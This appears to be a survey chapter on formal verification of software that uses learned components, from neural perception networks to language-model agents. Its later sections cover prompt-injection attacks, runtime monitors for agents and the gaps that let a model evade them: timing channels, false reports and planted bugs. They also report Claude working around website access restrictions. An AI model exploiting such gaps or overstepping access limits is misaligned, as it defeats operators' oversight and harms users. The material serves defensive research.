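In the earlier example of a program that adds up non-negative integers from a set, the contracts can refer only to functions that report on the set without changing it, such as whether it is empty and what its smallest element is. Dualis finds two main contracts:

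- If the set is empty or its smallest element is at least 0, inserting a number that is at least 0 leaves the smallest element at least 0.
- If the set is not empty and its smallest element is at least 0, removal returns a number that is at least 0. Afterwards the set is empty or its smallest element is still at least 0.

These contracts hold for any program that uses the library. If the library has no function for the smallest element, no such contracts are available. Dualis can then use a contextual contract, which only has to hold for the calls that this program makes. In this example, the contract is "removal from a non-empty set returns a number that is at least 0". It would be false for a program that inserts −5, but this program never does. The fuzzer checks a contextual contract by running the whole program instead of the library alone.

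Uppar and colleagues tested Dualis on 43 C++ programs that call libraries of 100 to 3,000 lines. SeaHorn, an established automatic verifier, could handle only seven of them. The table compares ways of proposing contracts:

| Source of the proposed contracts | Solved with contracts for any caller | Solved with contextual contracts |
|---|---|---|
| cvc5, a solver that does not aim for general conditions | 10 | 15 |
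| Decision trees | 19 | 21 |
| Decision trees using conditions from a language model | 25 | 28 |
| Language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 38 | 41 |

The language model can safely make proposals because the solver and the fuzzer check each one. The researchers reviewed the final contracts, partly by hand and partly with a solver, and found all of them correct. Another 30 minutes of fuzzing per contract revealed no violations. These results held even though the fuzzer's tests had covered only about half of the possible steps between blocks of code.

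Uppar and colleagues also explain how the method can accept an incorrect program. Suppose the program inserts a negative number only if a random running total equals 1,729. A fuzzer that runs the whole program will probably never trigger this. The contextual contract "removal returns a number that is at least 0" then passes every test, and the proof built on it is wrong. The same contract would fail if it had to hold for any caller, because a fuzzer that calls the library directly can insert a negative number at once.

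They measured this risk by adding rare faults of this kind to 15 of the programs, which gave 30 incorrect versions. Testing found none of the faults. Dualis accepted none of these versions when it used contracts for any caller, but it accepted 11 when it used contextual contracts. The faults were artificial and the sample is small, but the 11 wrong proofs are a reason to prefer the stricter kind of contract whenever one is available.

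The method can still reject programs whose faults testing would miss. In another example, a function returns 2 when the caller guesses a hidden number and 0 otherwise, and the hidden number changes after each correct guess. The program adds up the results and asserts that the total is never 1,220. A fuzzer is unlikely to reach that total, which takes 610 correct guesses. But a single correct guess shows that the function can return 2. Every later contract has to allow this, so the proof correctly fails.

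A contextual contract for a learned estimator would cover only the images that appear when the whole car runs in a simulator. A kind of fog that the simulator almost never produces would have the same effect as the total of 1,729.

### Assumptions about the surrounding code

The unknown part can also be the code that calls a component. Verifying a library on its own requires assumptions about its callers, and two studies from 2026 generate these assumptions automatically.

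*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu et al., 2026) responds to OSS-Verify, a project by Anthropic and Theorem in which language-model agents write machine-checked proofs about open-source libraries. OSS-Verify takes its assumptions from fuzz harnesses, small programs that developers write to feed random data to a library. A typical harness makes one fixed series of calls, so the proof covers only that series.

In one example, a library opens a stream of data, reads from it and closes it. The harness reads once, and a proof shows that it doesn't crash on any input up to 64 MB. But the library limits each read to the total length of the stream instead of the remaining length. If a caller reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end. The proof is correct for a single read, but a user could easily mistake it for a proof about the whole library.

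Lim and colleagues replace the fuzz harness with one that can turn its input into any legal series of calls, so that a proof would cover every caller that follows the library's rules. Agents extract these rules from the code and documentation. If the rules are too strict, the harness excludes legitimate callers and can hide bugs. If they are too loose, a caller's mistakes, such as reading from a closed stream, count as library bugs.

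They built harnesses of this kind for 29 libraries, with 234 rules about the order of calls. On average, the new harnesses use 89.3% of each library's functions, compared with 22.1% for the fuzz harnesses. Ordinary testing with the new harnesses has already revealed new bugs, but the proofs remain open challenges because the prover now needs an invariant that holds after any legal series of calls.

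Amusuo, Le Lievre and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSOUP*, do complete proofs, with a more limited guarantee. Their system checks components of embedded operating systems for invalid memory accesses, but follows each loop only for a fixed number of rounds. It starts with almost no restrictions on the surrounding code, so the verifier reports many violations. For each violation, a language-model agent proposes a condition on the surrounding code that would prevent it, and tries to keep the condition weak. The system then compares the condition with the code that actually calls the component:

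- If every caller meets the condition, it becomes an explicit assumption of the proof.
- If a caller breaks the condition without causing the violation, the agent weakens the condition.
- If a caller breaks the condition and causes the violation, the system reports a bug.

Das and colleagues' angelic verifier accepts an assumption if it is plausible, whereas AutoSOUP looks for evidence that the assumption is true. A small change in an assumption can determine whether the verifier finds a bug. In a simplified example, a loop writes records to an array of 10 entries and runs one iteration too many. The verifier finds the write past the end of the array if the assumption allows exactly 10 records, but not if it requires fewer than 10.

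Before AutoSOUP added these assumptions, the verifier proved an average of about 413 of 580 memory-safety properties per component. Afterwards it proved about 532 of 539. To test whether the assumptions hid real bugs, Amusuo and colleagues put 60 known vulnerabilities back into the code. AutoSOUP exposed 40 of them, compared with 25 for an earlier verifier and 17 for a general coding agent. Only two of the 20 misses came from inaccurate assumptions. In six other misses, AutoSOUP found the dangerous line and the right condition, but all the callers met the condition, so the vulnerability could not be triggered. AutoSOUP also led to the discovery of 20 new vulnerabilities. Its check of the callers can fail if it overlooks one, which may happen when the program chooses which function to call at run time.

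### An assumption in place of a taxiing network

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) infers the condition that a learned component, TaxiNet, must meet. TaxiNet is a 24-layer network that helps an aircraft follow the centre line of a taxiway. It uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to the line. A controller then tells the aircraft to go straight, turn left or turn right. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centre line and never point more than 35 degrees away from it.

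The researchers model only the controller and the aircraft's motion, leaving out the camera and the network. They let the estimates take any value at any time. Before inferring anything, they check that the system is safe if every estimate is correct, much as Dreossi and colleagues did with a classifier that is always right.

Păsăreanu and colleagues then compute the weakest assumption on the estimates, a small state machine that accepts the sequences of estimates that keep the aircraft safe. The algorithm marks every state of the model in which a safety property fails. It then works backwards, also marking the states that can lead to these through steps the network cannot influence, such as the aircraft's movement after a command. The assumption forbids any estimate that leads to a marked state. They prove that the system is safe with a given perception component exactly when the component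 meets the assumption. If the assumption were empty, no network could make the system safe, and the answer under the existential reading would be "no".

The coarsest version of the model divides positions and angles into three ranges each, which gives nine possible estimates. If the aircraft is between 2.7 m and 8 m to the right of the line and points more than 11.66 degrees to the right, the controller must turn left, and it does so for three of the nine estimates. One of the three wrongly puts the aircraft in the middle of the taxiway, but this error is harmless as long as the estimated angle is correct.

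With finer ranges, the assumption grows much more slowly than the model it comes from:

| Position ranges | Possible estimates | States in the model of controller and aircraft | States in the assumption | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 |
| 15 | 45 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 |
| 51 | 153 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 |
| 101 | 303 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 |

None of these figures depends on the size of the network. The remaining step is to show that TaxiNet meets the assumption, which Păsăreanu and colleagues consider infeasible to prove formally. They use the assumption in two other ways.

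The first is testing. The full assumption yields rules for single images, like the one that allows three estimates out of nine. A network that follows all these rules also meets the assumption. Testers can apply the rules to any image for which they know the true position, and the rules allow errors that do not affect safety. The study's industrial partner uses the rules to help write requirements for the network.

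The second is a runtime monitor that checks each estimate before the controller acts on it. The full assumption compares estimates with the true position, which the aircraft does not know while taxiing, so the monitor uses another computed assumption that mentions only the estimates. Suppose the aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead, and an estimate makes the controller turn right. In the coarse model, the aircraft is then on the right side of the taxiway and pointing right. The monitor now accepts only the three estimates that lead to a left turn and aborts the operation if it receives any of the other six.

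This works because each command has exactly one effect in the model, so the starting position and the commands determine where the aircraft is. The guarantee holds for any network, but only if the aircraft moves as the model predicts. If a real aircraft drifted in a crosswind, the monitor would track the wrong position and could accept an estimate that takes the aircraft off the taxiway.

To find out how often the monitor would abort, Păsăreanu and colleagues measured TaxiNet's errors on 11,108 images. In the coarse model built from these measurements, the network gives the correct position range 96% of the time when the aircraft is near the centre line, but only 32% of the time when the aircraft is on the left side, where the network otherwise reports the middle. A probabilistic model checker confirmed that the monitored system never breaks either safety property, and showed that the probability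 of an abort approaches 1 as the operation gets longer. This probability rises much more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. The study does not include a procedure for the aircraft to follow after an abort.

These probabilities depend on the images. According to *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, TaxiNet performs very differently in bright and dark conditions. The monitor would abort more often in lighting that causes more errors. The sequences it accepts would still be safe in the model, because the researchers computed the assumption without images.

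## Whether a learned component can be held to a specification

A universal proof applies to a particular car only if the estimator in that car meets the specification. The weakest specification that suffices for the braking program is that the estimate is at most 30 m whenever the obstacle is at most 20 m away. Critics doubt that anyone can establish this for a network that reads camera images, or even state it precisely in terms of images. Defenders reply that engineers already specify and prove useful properties of networks, and that a program can enforce others by checking the component's outputs as it runs.

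### Why perception resists definition

Seshia and colleagues give the example of a module that distinguishes humans from other objects. Its specification would have to state, for every possible image, whether it shows a human. They consider such specifications hard to write and, for some tasks, perhaps impossible. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) calls part of the difficulty the grounding problem. A logical formula about pedestrians needs terms such as "leg" or "height", but the network receives an array of pixels, and no formula identifies the arrays that contain a leg. According to *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023), the difficulty of specifying such tasks is also why learning suits them, since engineers can train a network without describing the task in detail.

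The braking program seems to escape the problem because its specification mentions only distances. But the network receives images, so the condition it has to meet is really:

For every image i that the camera could take of an obstacle at most 20 m away, h(i) ≤ 30

Unlike the number 30, the phrase "could take" is inexact, because it covers images of every kind of obstacle in every kind of light and weather, and nobody has a formula for that set.

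An engineer could avoid defining the set by allowing every array of pixels. The estimate would then have to be at most 30 for every array, so only an estimator that always triggers the brakes would pass. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) mentions this option, with every input value bounded between −1 and 1, and states that formal analysis of deep perception networks can hardly achieve useful results without a proper description of the inputs.

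Seshia and colleagues make a similar point about the car's surroundings. In rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter. Verifiers usually handle such gaps with a model that allows more behaviour than can really occur. For traffic, they expect such a model to produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless in practice.

### What engineers can specify

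Seshia and colleagues recommend stating requirements for the whole system. They also suggest that a "likely specification" of the component, inferred from its behaviour, is good enough for testing it. A universal proof cannot rely on that specification, however, because the proof no longer applies if the component departs from it, even if such a departure is unlikely.

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, point out that at least one useful property of image networks already has a formal definition. A network f is robust around a known input a if:

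∀x (‖x − a‖ ≤ ε → ‖f(x) − f(a)‖ ≤ δ)

Here ‖x − a‖ is the distance between the two inputs, for example the largest change in any pixel. If x is within ε of a, their outputs therefore differ by at most δ. The definition doesn't refer to obstacles or pedestrians. It also covers images not in any data set, so training on examples alone cannot guarantee it.

Suppose a photograph shows an obstacle 18 m away and the estimator returns 24. If the estimator is robust around this photograph with δ = 5, every image within ε of it gets an estimate of at most 29, and the car brakes for all of them. The argument also depends on knowing the photograph's true distance and on the estimate being low enough. An estimator that returns 50 for every image is perfectly robust, but a car using it never brakes.

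Other properties refer to what the inputs mean. ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark for network verifiers, is a collision-avoidance network for aircraft that receives five measurements, such as the distance and the angles between the aircraft. The engineers who designed the software wrote nine properties for it. One forbids the advice "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. A verifier can check this property because "directly ahead" is a range of values for one of the inputs.

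The defenders' reply is therefore strong for networks that receive a few measurements, including the controllers that VerSAILLE checked. It is weaker for images, as Cordeiro and colleagues acknowledge. In most cases, there is no precise mathematical definition of the inputs a network will receive in operation. The usual substitute is a small region around each training image. No guarantee covers a foggy image outside these regions, even if the network is robust around every training image.

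Some of the remaining obstacles are practical. In the standard query language for network verifiers, the one-line robustness formula for a small image network takes a couple of thousand lines. The language also can't express a property of two networks together. Cordeiro and colleagues describe newer languages, such as CAISAR and Vehicle, that remove these obstacles, but a better language doesn't supply the missing definition of which images are relevant.

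### Three ways to support the assumption

An engineer who has written a specification still needs reason to believe that the component meets it. That reason can come from a proof, tests, or a runtime monitor that blocks or replaces any output that violates the specification.

| Support | What it covers | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Proof about the network | every input in a stated set | real inputs belonging to that set |
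| n random tests without a failure | a failure rate of at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence | operation resembling the tests |
| Runtime monitor | every output that the program acts on | a correct check and a safe fallback |

#### Proof for the stated inputs

Several researchers have tried to replace the missing definition of relevant images with something a verifier can use. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, use a simulator. The engineer describes a scene by a list of parameters, such as the obstacle's position, and the simulator turns the scene s into an image. For the braking program, the property would be:

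∀s (the obstacle in s is at most 20 m away → h(image(s)) ≤ 30)

Every term now has an exact meaning, and a proof covers all the images the simulator could generate, not just those it has generated for tests. Girard-Satabin and colleagues proved a property of this kind for a toy version of a car's perception unit. The proof doesn't cover real images that the simulator cannot produce.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses a second network in the specification. Engineers train a network g to recognise stop signs rather than define a stop sign in logic. They can then require, for example, that the driving network never outputs "accelerate" when g detects one. If g misses a damaged sign, this property does not restrict the driving network, and the proof still succeeds. The paper recommends giving g a different architecture from the driving network's if possible, and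 suggests that regulators could publish reference networks.

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) defines a set of inputs by which units they activate in the network being verified, and shows how to prove that the network never misclassifies any input with a given activation pattern. Its tool derives the patterns from the network and its training data. Such a set can contain images far from every training image, but testing is still needed to find out whether a real photograph of a stop sign will produce the expected pattern.

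*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* offers a useful standard for these substitutes, by which a specification must describe a large set of cases, have a formal meaning, allow automatic reasoning, and have limits that a person can understand by examining it. A simulator, a second network or an activation pattern can meet the first three requirements. The last is hard for all of them to meet, especially the networks. It matters because an engineer has to know which images a specification includes to judge whether a proof covers real roads.

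#### What a series of clean tests establishes

Testing requires a way to draw relevant images at random, but not a formula that defines them. Chen, Lii and colleagues (2015), in *PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis*, explain the reasoning with a shipment of goods too large to inspect completely. If the true failure rate is more than ε, the probability that n independent tests all succeed is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ. When n is large enough that this bound is below 5%, n successes out of n tests give 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most ε.

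For ε = 0.001, the engineer needs 0.999ⁿ < 0.05, which first holds at n = 2,995. So if the car brakes correctly for 2,995 random images of obstacles within 20 m, the engineer can state with 95% confidence that it fails for at most 0.1% of such images. In general, n tests without a failure bound the failure rate at about 3/n, because (1 − ε)ⁿ is close to e^(−nε) and e⁻³ is about 0.05. The 95% confidence means that if the failure rate were above 0.1%, fewer than 5% of such test series would be free of failures.

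This result is much weaker than what the universal reading requires. "The estimator fails for at most 0.1% of the images" is also a specification, but it allows unsafe interpretations, since a single image for which the car fails to brake is a violation. If a fleet of cars makes a million such decisions a day, a rate of 0.1% allows 1,000 failures a day. To support a rate of one in a billion, the engineer would need about three billion tests without a failure.

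The bound also applies only to the distribution from which the test images were drawn. Suppose one test image in 2,000 shows thick fog, and the estimator fails on exactly those images. The failure rate is 0.05%, and the probability that 2,995 random tests include no foggy image is about 22%. An engineer who sees no failures in those tests correctly reports a failure rate of at most 0.1%. In a valley where one image in five shows thick fog, the same estimator fails 20% of the time.

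The tests must also be independent. A camera running at 25 frames per second records 2,995 frames in about two minutes, but those frames mostly show the same scene, so they provide far less evidence than 2,995 separate drives.

Random tests can support a universal claim if the estimate depends only on the distance. With 21 equally likely distances, a single unsafe distance would cause failures in about 4.8% of cases, so a failure rate of at most 0.1% rules out any unsafe distance. But a single unsafe camera image would barely affect the failure rate, so the same bound can't rule one out.

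Chen and colleagues use the same statistics for ordinary software. They sample the paths a program can take, learn a simple model of all possible paths, and search it for a path that leads to an error. If the model contains no such path, they report the program as correct with a stated error probability and confidence.

#### Monitors and their fallbacks

A runtime monitor removes the need to trust the component at all. Suppose the car also has a radar whose reading r is within 5 m of the true distance. The program can then check each estimate before using it:

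```
x = h(image);
if (x < r - 5 || x > r + 5)
    brake = true;
else
    brake = (x <= 30);
```

If the monitor accepts x, then x is within 5 m of r, and r is within 5 m of the true distance, so the estimate is off by at most 10 m, which is the bound that guaranteed braking. If the monitor rejects x, the car brakes anyway. The program is therefore safe under the universal reading with an empty specification for h and without a definition of a relevant image.

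The proof now depends on the radar and on what the program does after a rejection. Braking is a poor fallback if the road is clear for 60 m, because a car behind may hit the braking car. Using r instead of x avoids this, since the radar reads at most 25 m when the obstacle is within 20 m and at least 55 m when it is 60 m away. But then the radar could control the brakes alone, and the engineer has little reason to keep the network unless it performs better in ordinary driving.

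Seshia and colleagues recommend this combination of design-time proof and run-time recovery for systems such as self-driving cars. They mention the Simplex technique, which pairs a complex, error-prone module with a simpler, verified backup. The system must switch to the backup while the backup can still keep it safe. For example, a backup that needs 20 m to stop the car cannot prevent a collision if the monitor detects the problem 10 m from an obstacle.

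A monitor also needs enough information to check the output. An estimate from a camera image is hard to check without another sensor, although TaxiNet's monitor did so by tracking the aircraft's movements. A language model's output is often easier to check because the program can read the whole request, such as one to delete a file, before acting on it.

### Language models that may return anything

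Software that calls a language model often includes instructions for good behaviour in the prompt without enforcing them. Weng and colleagues distinguish constraints that the prompt merely states, those that code checks, and those that the model cannot break because it lacks the necessary tool. Of the constraints they found in prompts, 67% were merely stated. One coding agent, Codewhale, runs a reply as Python code if the reply contains a certain marker. It checks that the reply contains code, but not that anyone approved running it.

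At 82% of the call sites, the program checks something both before and after the call, yet 63% of the constraints that Weng and colleagues expected were missing or too weak. They then tested 60 ways such gaps might cause harm and triggered 38 of them in running systems. A small code change that enforced the missing constraint stopped all 38.

The alternative is to assume nothing about the model. Each reply can be any text, and a monitor decides which of the requested actions take effect:

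```
action = model(history);
if (allowed(history, action))
    run(action);
else
    refuse(action);
```

The system starts in a safe state. If "allowed" accepts only actions that lead from one safe state to another, and a refused action changes nothing, then by induction the system stays safe for every possible series of replies. This proof doesn't depend on the model's size or training, or on whether the model gives the same reply twice.

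There are practical reasons for this caution. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude, among other things, worked around restrictions on real websites to reach data that required a token or a fee. The company describes the real-world impact as minimal.

### A machine-checked proof about a governing interpreter

*Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (McCann, 2026) uses the proof assistant Rocq to prove that any program stays safe when a particular interpreter runs it. The interpreter is part of a workflow system from Mashin, McCann's employer. Programs in this system cannot access the network or call a language model directly. Instead, they issue requests, and the interpreter runs four checks on each one, including one for trust and one for permissions. If a request passes, the interpreter carries it out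 and records it. If not, the interpreter loops forever and takes no further action.

The theorem covers every program, including programs that never stop, and every possible response from a language model. Its strength depends on the definition of "safe", which attaches a flag to each point of a run and allows input or output only while the flag is "true". The flag starts as "false", and a check sets it to "true". A program that acts without an earlier check is therefore unsafe, as McCann also proves.

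However, in the published definition a check sets the flag to "true" whatever its result, and nothing sets it back to "false". A program that ran one check, got the answer "no" and then deleted every file would still count as safe. The main theorem alone does not rule out this behavior. The interpreter does not behave this way, and a separate theorem shows that a denied request causes no input or output.

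Neither theorem shows that the checks make the right decisions. If the permission check wrongly approves the deletion of a customer database, the deletion still counts as "safe" under the safety theorem. McCann accepts that this theorem covers whether requests pass through the checks, not whether a policy is appropriate. The proof also assumes that the running system matches the Rocq model. To test this, McCann compared the two on more than 70,000 random series of requests. The comparison revealed a real bug on the 188th input and found no disagreements after the repair.

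### Proofs that include the policy

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) proves a stronger kind of result, because its definition of safety includes what the operator has permitted. Its example is an agent that looks for security flaws in a client's website. The operator allows the agent to contact only addresses under example.com, use only the web methods GET and HEAD (which normally just read data), make at most 10,000 requests, and send reports only to the operator's dashboard. The monitor compares each action with these limits and with the actions so far, so it accepts the 10,000th request and refuses the next one.

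One of the client's pages contains a hidden instruction to send all the findings to another website. This kind of attack, which plants instructions in material that a model reads, is called prompt injection. If the model follows the instruction, the monitor blocks the request because the address is out of scope. The theorem covers every action that the monitor accepts and requires no assumptions about the model, which may be under an attacker's control or deliberately trying to break the contract. The proof assistant Lean 4 checked the core theorems.

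The theorem's main assumption is that the monitor receives a correct description of every effect before it happens. The theorem does not cover a tool that opens its own network connection. It may also fail to apply if the monitor is in the wrong place. For example, a monitor in the operating system's kernel receives web traffic only in encrypted form, so it cannot distinguish a permitted GET request from a forbidden POST request.

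*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) addresses how to describe effects correctly. Its agents type commands into a terminal, and a command that starts a script doesn't show which files the script will use. Tether therefore runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records what the command does and holds back its network requests. A monitor written in Lean 4 then checks the recorded actions against the policy. If all of them are permitted, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the requests. Otherwise, it discards both.

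In their example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and issues the same upload command again. Tether labels the inventory as sensitive and passes the label to any copy, so it allows the first upload and blocks the second. The attacker cannot avoid the block by making several copies first. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes information has flowed between them, even if it hasn't. Like the universal reading in general, this assumption causes some false alarms but keeps the monitor from missing a real flow.

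Sistla and colleagues measured this trade-off on two sets of recorded coding tasks:

| Benchmark | Runs with an attack | Harmless runs | Attacks blocked, among traceable runs | Harmless runs blocked, among traceable runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 | 218 | 100% | 2.3% |
| LinuxArena | 145 | 1,372 | 100% | 5.0% |

The figures leave out runs that involve databases or background services, whose effects Tether can detect and block but cannot trace in detail. They also leave out attacks that break no rule about the flow of information. For example, an agent asked to edit a file could add a deliberate bug while writing only to the file it was supposed to change.

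Other projects verify different parts of such a system. *LEANGUARD* (2026) proves in Lean that its policy checker allows an action exactly when the history of events satisfies the policy's formal meaning. *PerMIT* (2026) protects an agent's long-term memory and represents the language model in its Lean proofs as an arbitrary function. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that related systems have appeared at peer-reviewed conferences in 2026, including AgentSpec, a language for writing constraints on agents, and CaMeL, which keeps untrusted data away from the part of the program that decides what to do.

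### When the proof needs an assumption about the model

Secrecy is harder to handle than a list of forbidden actions. An email assistant that tells people when its user is free reveals private data by design, so a rule against revealing anything would make it useless. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) therefore compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The agent counts as secure if it reveals nothing to an attacker beyond what the reference agent would reveal.

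In one example, an agent looks up the user's account number, then reads and summarises an email. The email contains an instruction to open a web address that includes the account number. The defence is to withdraw the web tool when the agent reads the email. If the plan withdraws the tool only afterwards, the model can use it before then. Dongol proved in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL that a plan is secure in this sense if it permanently withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call, no later than when the agent reads the first untrusted text.

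This theorem assumes that each injected instruction causes a single call and that the model follows instructions on a schedule fixed in advance. It therefore does not cover a model whose compliance depends on a secret or on the monitor's earlier answers. The guarantee is also limited to attackers who see the content and order of messages but not their timing. In another example, the agent is secure against such attackers, but an attacker who can also measure the timing learns whether a secret equals the reply that the user approved.

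Proofs of this kind are also more informative than tests against known attacks, because attackers choose their inputs. A failure rate measured on known attacks does not bound the failure rate against an attacker who has studied the defence. Dongol cites work in which attackers who adapted in this way defeated twelve recent defences.

### The cost of refusing actions

A monitor that refuses everything is secure, as Dongol points out, so someone has to check separately that the agent can still complete its tasks. Even a well-designed monitor can leave an agent stuck halfway through a task, and in McCann's model a refused request ends all progress.

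*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) verifies a plan before the agent acts, which gives the agent a fallback. In one example, an airline's policy allows cancellation only if the booking is less than a day old and the passenger has not yet flown. The agent's first plan checks the age of the booking but not the flights. The automated verifier Dafny rejects this plan before the agent calls any tool, and the agent has to repair it. A monitor still checks every call, since the agent may depart from the plan. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can look up the remaining permitted steps in the plan.

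The researchers tested the system on 207 tasks with four language models. It never broke a policy, whereas the other methods followed the policies in at most 93% of cases. It also completed 1.7 times as many tasks, on average, as the best of the other methods. A language model wrote the first formal version of the policies, but the researchers still had to compare it with the written policy clause by clause and add missing rules by hand.

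Checking also takes extra computation. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) reports that agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) when a verifier examined their actions.

### What a monitor cannot enforce

A monitor that only blocks actions can enforce safety properties, because every violation becomes visible at a definite step. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) refers to security automata, a classical model of which safety properties monitors can enforce. Such a monitor cannot guarantee that every request eventually gets an answer, because it can block a bad reply but can't make the model produce a good one.

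David and colleagues list further limits. The monitor in their model does not examine the content of a permitted message, so a report to the operator's dashboard may be false, or an allowed request may contain an attack. A model can also transmit a secret through the timing of permitted actions. Finally, the monitor enforces the policy the operator writes, even if that policy is wrong.

The critics' argument therefore applies to agents too. "The agent contacts only example.com" is easy to specify, but "the report is honest" is as hard to define as "the image shows a pedestrian". *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found weaknesses at every stage. The formal specification may not match what people meant, the verifier may use an inaccurate model, and the monitor may block individual unsafe actions without making the whole task safe.

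### Evidence that would settle the disagreement

For perception, a fair test would fix in advance a contract tight enough for the program proof. Independent testers would then measure how often the estimator breaks it in places, seasons and lighting that were not used to train the estimator or set the contract. If violations were as rare as predicted, the defenders would have a strong case for using such contracts, though not a proof. If every contract that held in the new conditions were too loose for the program proof, the critics would be right. The twelve cruise-control scenarios that stayed unsafe, possibly because the learned contract had gaps, are weak evidence for the critics.

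For language models, we lack evidence about harm more than about proofs. Researchers could collect harmful actions that agents took in real use, and ask people who had not seen those actions to write policies for the same tasks. They could then count how many of the actions the policies would have blocked, how many bypassed the monitor and how many broke no rule. Better containment can deal with actions that bypass the monitor. If most of the harm broke no rule, the properties that matter most for language models would be as hard to specify as what counts as a pedestrian.

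## Whether the component that was verified is the one that will run

A component check shows that one particular network N meets its contract, but this protects a car only if the car runs N. Often the engineer knows the network's weights and intends to keep them. The specification can then be as exact as possible, namely "h = N", and the two readings become:

Universal: ∀h (h = N → Safe(h))

Existential: ∃h (h = N ∧ Safe(h))

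With only one interpretation left, both formulas are true exactly when Safe(N) is true, so the choice between the readings no longer seems to matter. The engineer can analyse the program and the network together without writing a contract.

### Analysing a program together with its network

*Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2021) did this for C programs. Its benchmark, Racetrack, is a program of about 400 lines that steers a vehicle across a grid. At each step, the program gives a network 14 numbers describing the vehicle's position, velocity and distance from goals and obstacles. The network, which has 64 units in each hidden layer, picks one of nine accelerations. The vehicle must reach a goal within 50 steps without hitting an obstacle. The step limit makes this a safety property, because a run that has not reached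 a goal after 50 steps has failed.

Two existing analysers exchange results while the analysis is running:

1. The program analyser, Crab, computes the set of values that each variable can have at each point in the program.
2. When it reaches the call to the network, it passes on the set of possible inputs.
3. A network analyser, either DeepSymbol or ERAN, pushes this whole set through the layers. It returns a set that contains every output the network can give for those inputs.
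4. Crab continues with these outputs only, moves the vehicle and checks for a crash. It then returns to the start of the loop and repeats the process until the sets stop growing.

In the braking program, Crab would pass "d is from 16 to 20" to the network analyser, which might return "the estimate is from 14 to 29", and that range is enough to prove that the car brakes.

Information can get lost between the two tools. Suppose the network can only return move 1 or move 7. A program analyser that stores a single interval has to record "1 to 7", which adds five moves the network never returns. This loss prevented proofs in Racetrack, so Christakis and colleagues used a version of Crab that can store several separate intervals.

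They tested 26 variants of the benchmark, which differed in the map, the amount of training, the source of randomness and the program's own precautions. In one group, the program could ignore the network at any step and leave the velocity unchanged, except within three cells of an obstacle. In another, the vehicle could take any acceleration to which the network might give a confidence above 0.25. The table shows the number of start cells with a complete proof for well-trained networks:

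| Map | Crab alone | With DeepSymbol | With ERAN | Several accelerations allowed, DeepSymbol | Several accelerations allowed, ERAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 35 cells | 0 | 216 | 214 | 170 | 181 |
| 30 × 33 cells | 0 | 455 | 459 | 109 | 131 |
| 45 × 50 cells | 0 | 499 | 485 | 195 | 203 |

Crab alone had to allow for any acceleration from the network, which is the universal reading with an empty specification. It produced no proofs this way, but with the network known, the analysis produced proofs for the vast majority of start cells. The last two columns show how quickly the proofs disappear as the network's choice becomes less certain. A start cell without a proof may still be safe, because the sets can contain values that never occur.

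The results also depend on which network the program calls. Christakis and colleagues repeated the analysis of the same program with networks that earned about 50% or 30% of the maximum reward in training, instead of more than 70%. They could generally prove fewer start cells safe with these networks.

### The function in the proof and the function in the car

Safe(N) is a statement about a mathematical function. The car runs software, written N̂ here, that computes this function with rounded numbers.

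Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, came across the difference while verifying a car that a network steers along a path. Their proof uses a barrier certificate, a function B of the car's state. B is at most 0 in every starting state and above 0 in every unsafe state, and it decreases whenever it equals 0, so the car can never reach an unsafe state. They use MATLAB simulations to find a candidate for B and the solver dReal to check it.

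Tuncali and colleagues point out that MATLAB and dReal may interpret the network's exponential functions and weights slightly differently. This is harmless for the simulations, because dReal rejects a bad candidate. But they assume that the controller installed in the car uses the same functions and weights as the dReal queries.

dReal confirms that B falls at a rate of more than 10⁻⁶. If a change of 1 in the steering output can change this rate by up to 10, the proof is guaranteed to hold only when the steering outputs of the verified network and the running one differ by at most 10⁻⁷. Rounding a single number near 1 to 32 bits can cause an error of 6 × 10⁻⁸, and a network performs many such operations. With 64-bit numbers, the rounding errors would normally be far below the limit.

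Rounding can also break properties that are obvious in exact arithmetic. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) give the example of SoftSign in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. This activation function divides x by |x| + 1, and over the real numbers it never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but the slightly larger input 15.00000286 gives a smaller output, about 0.93749994.

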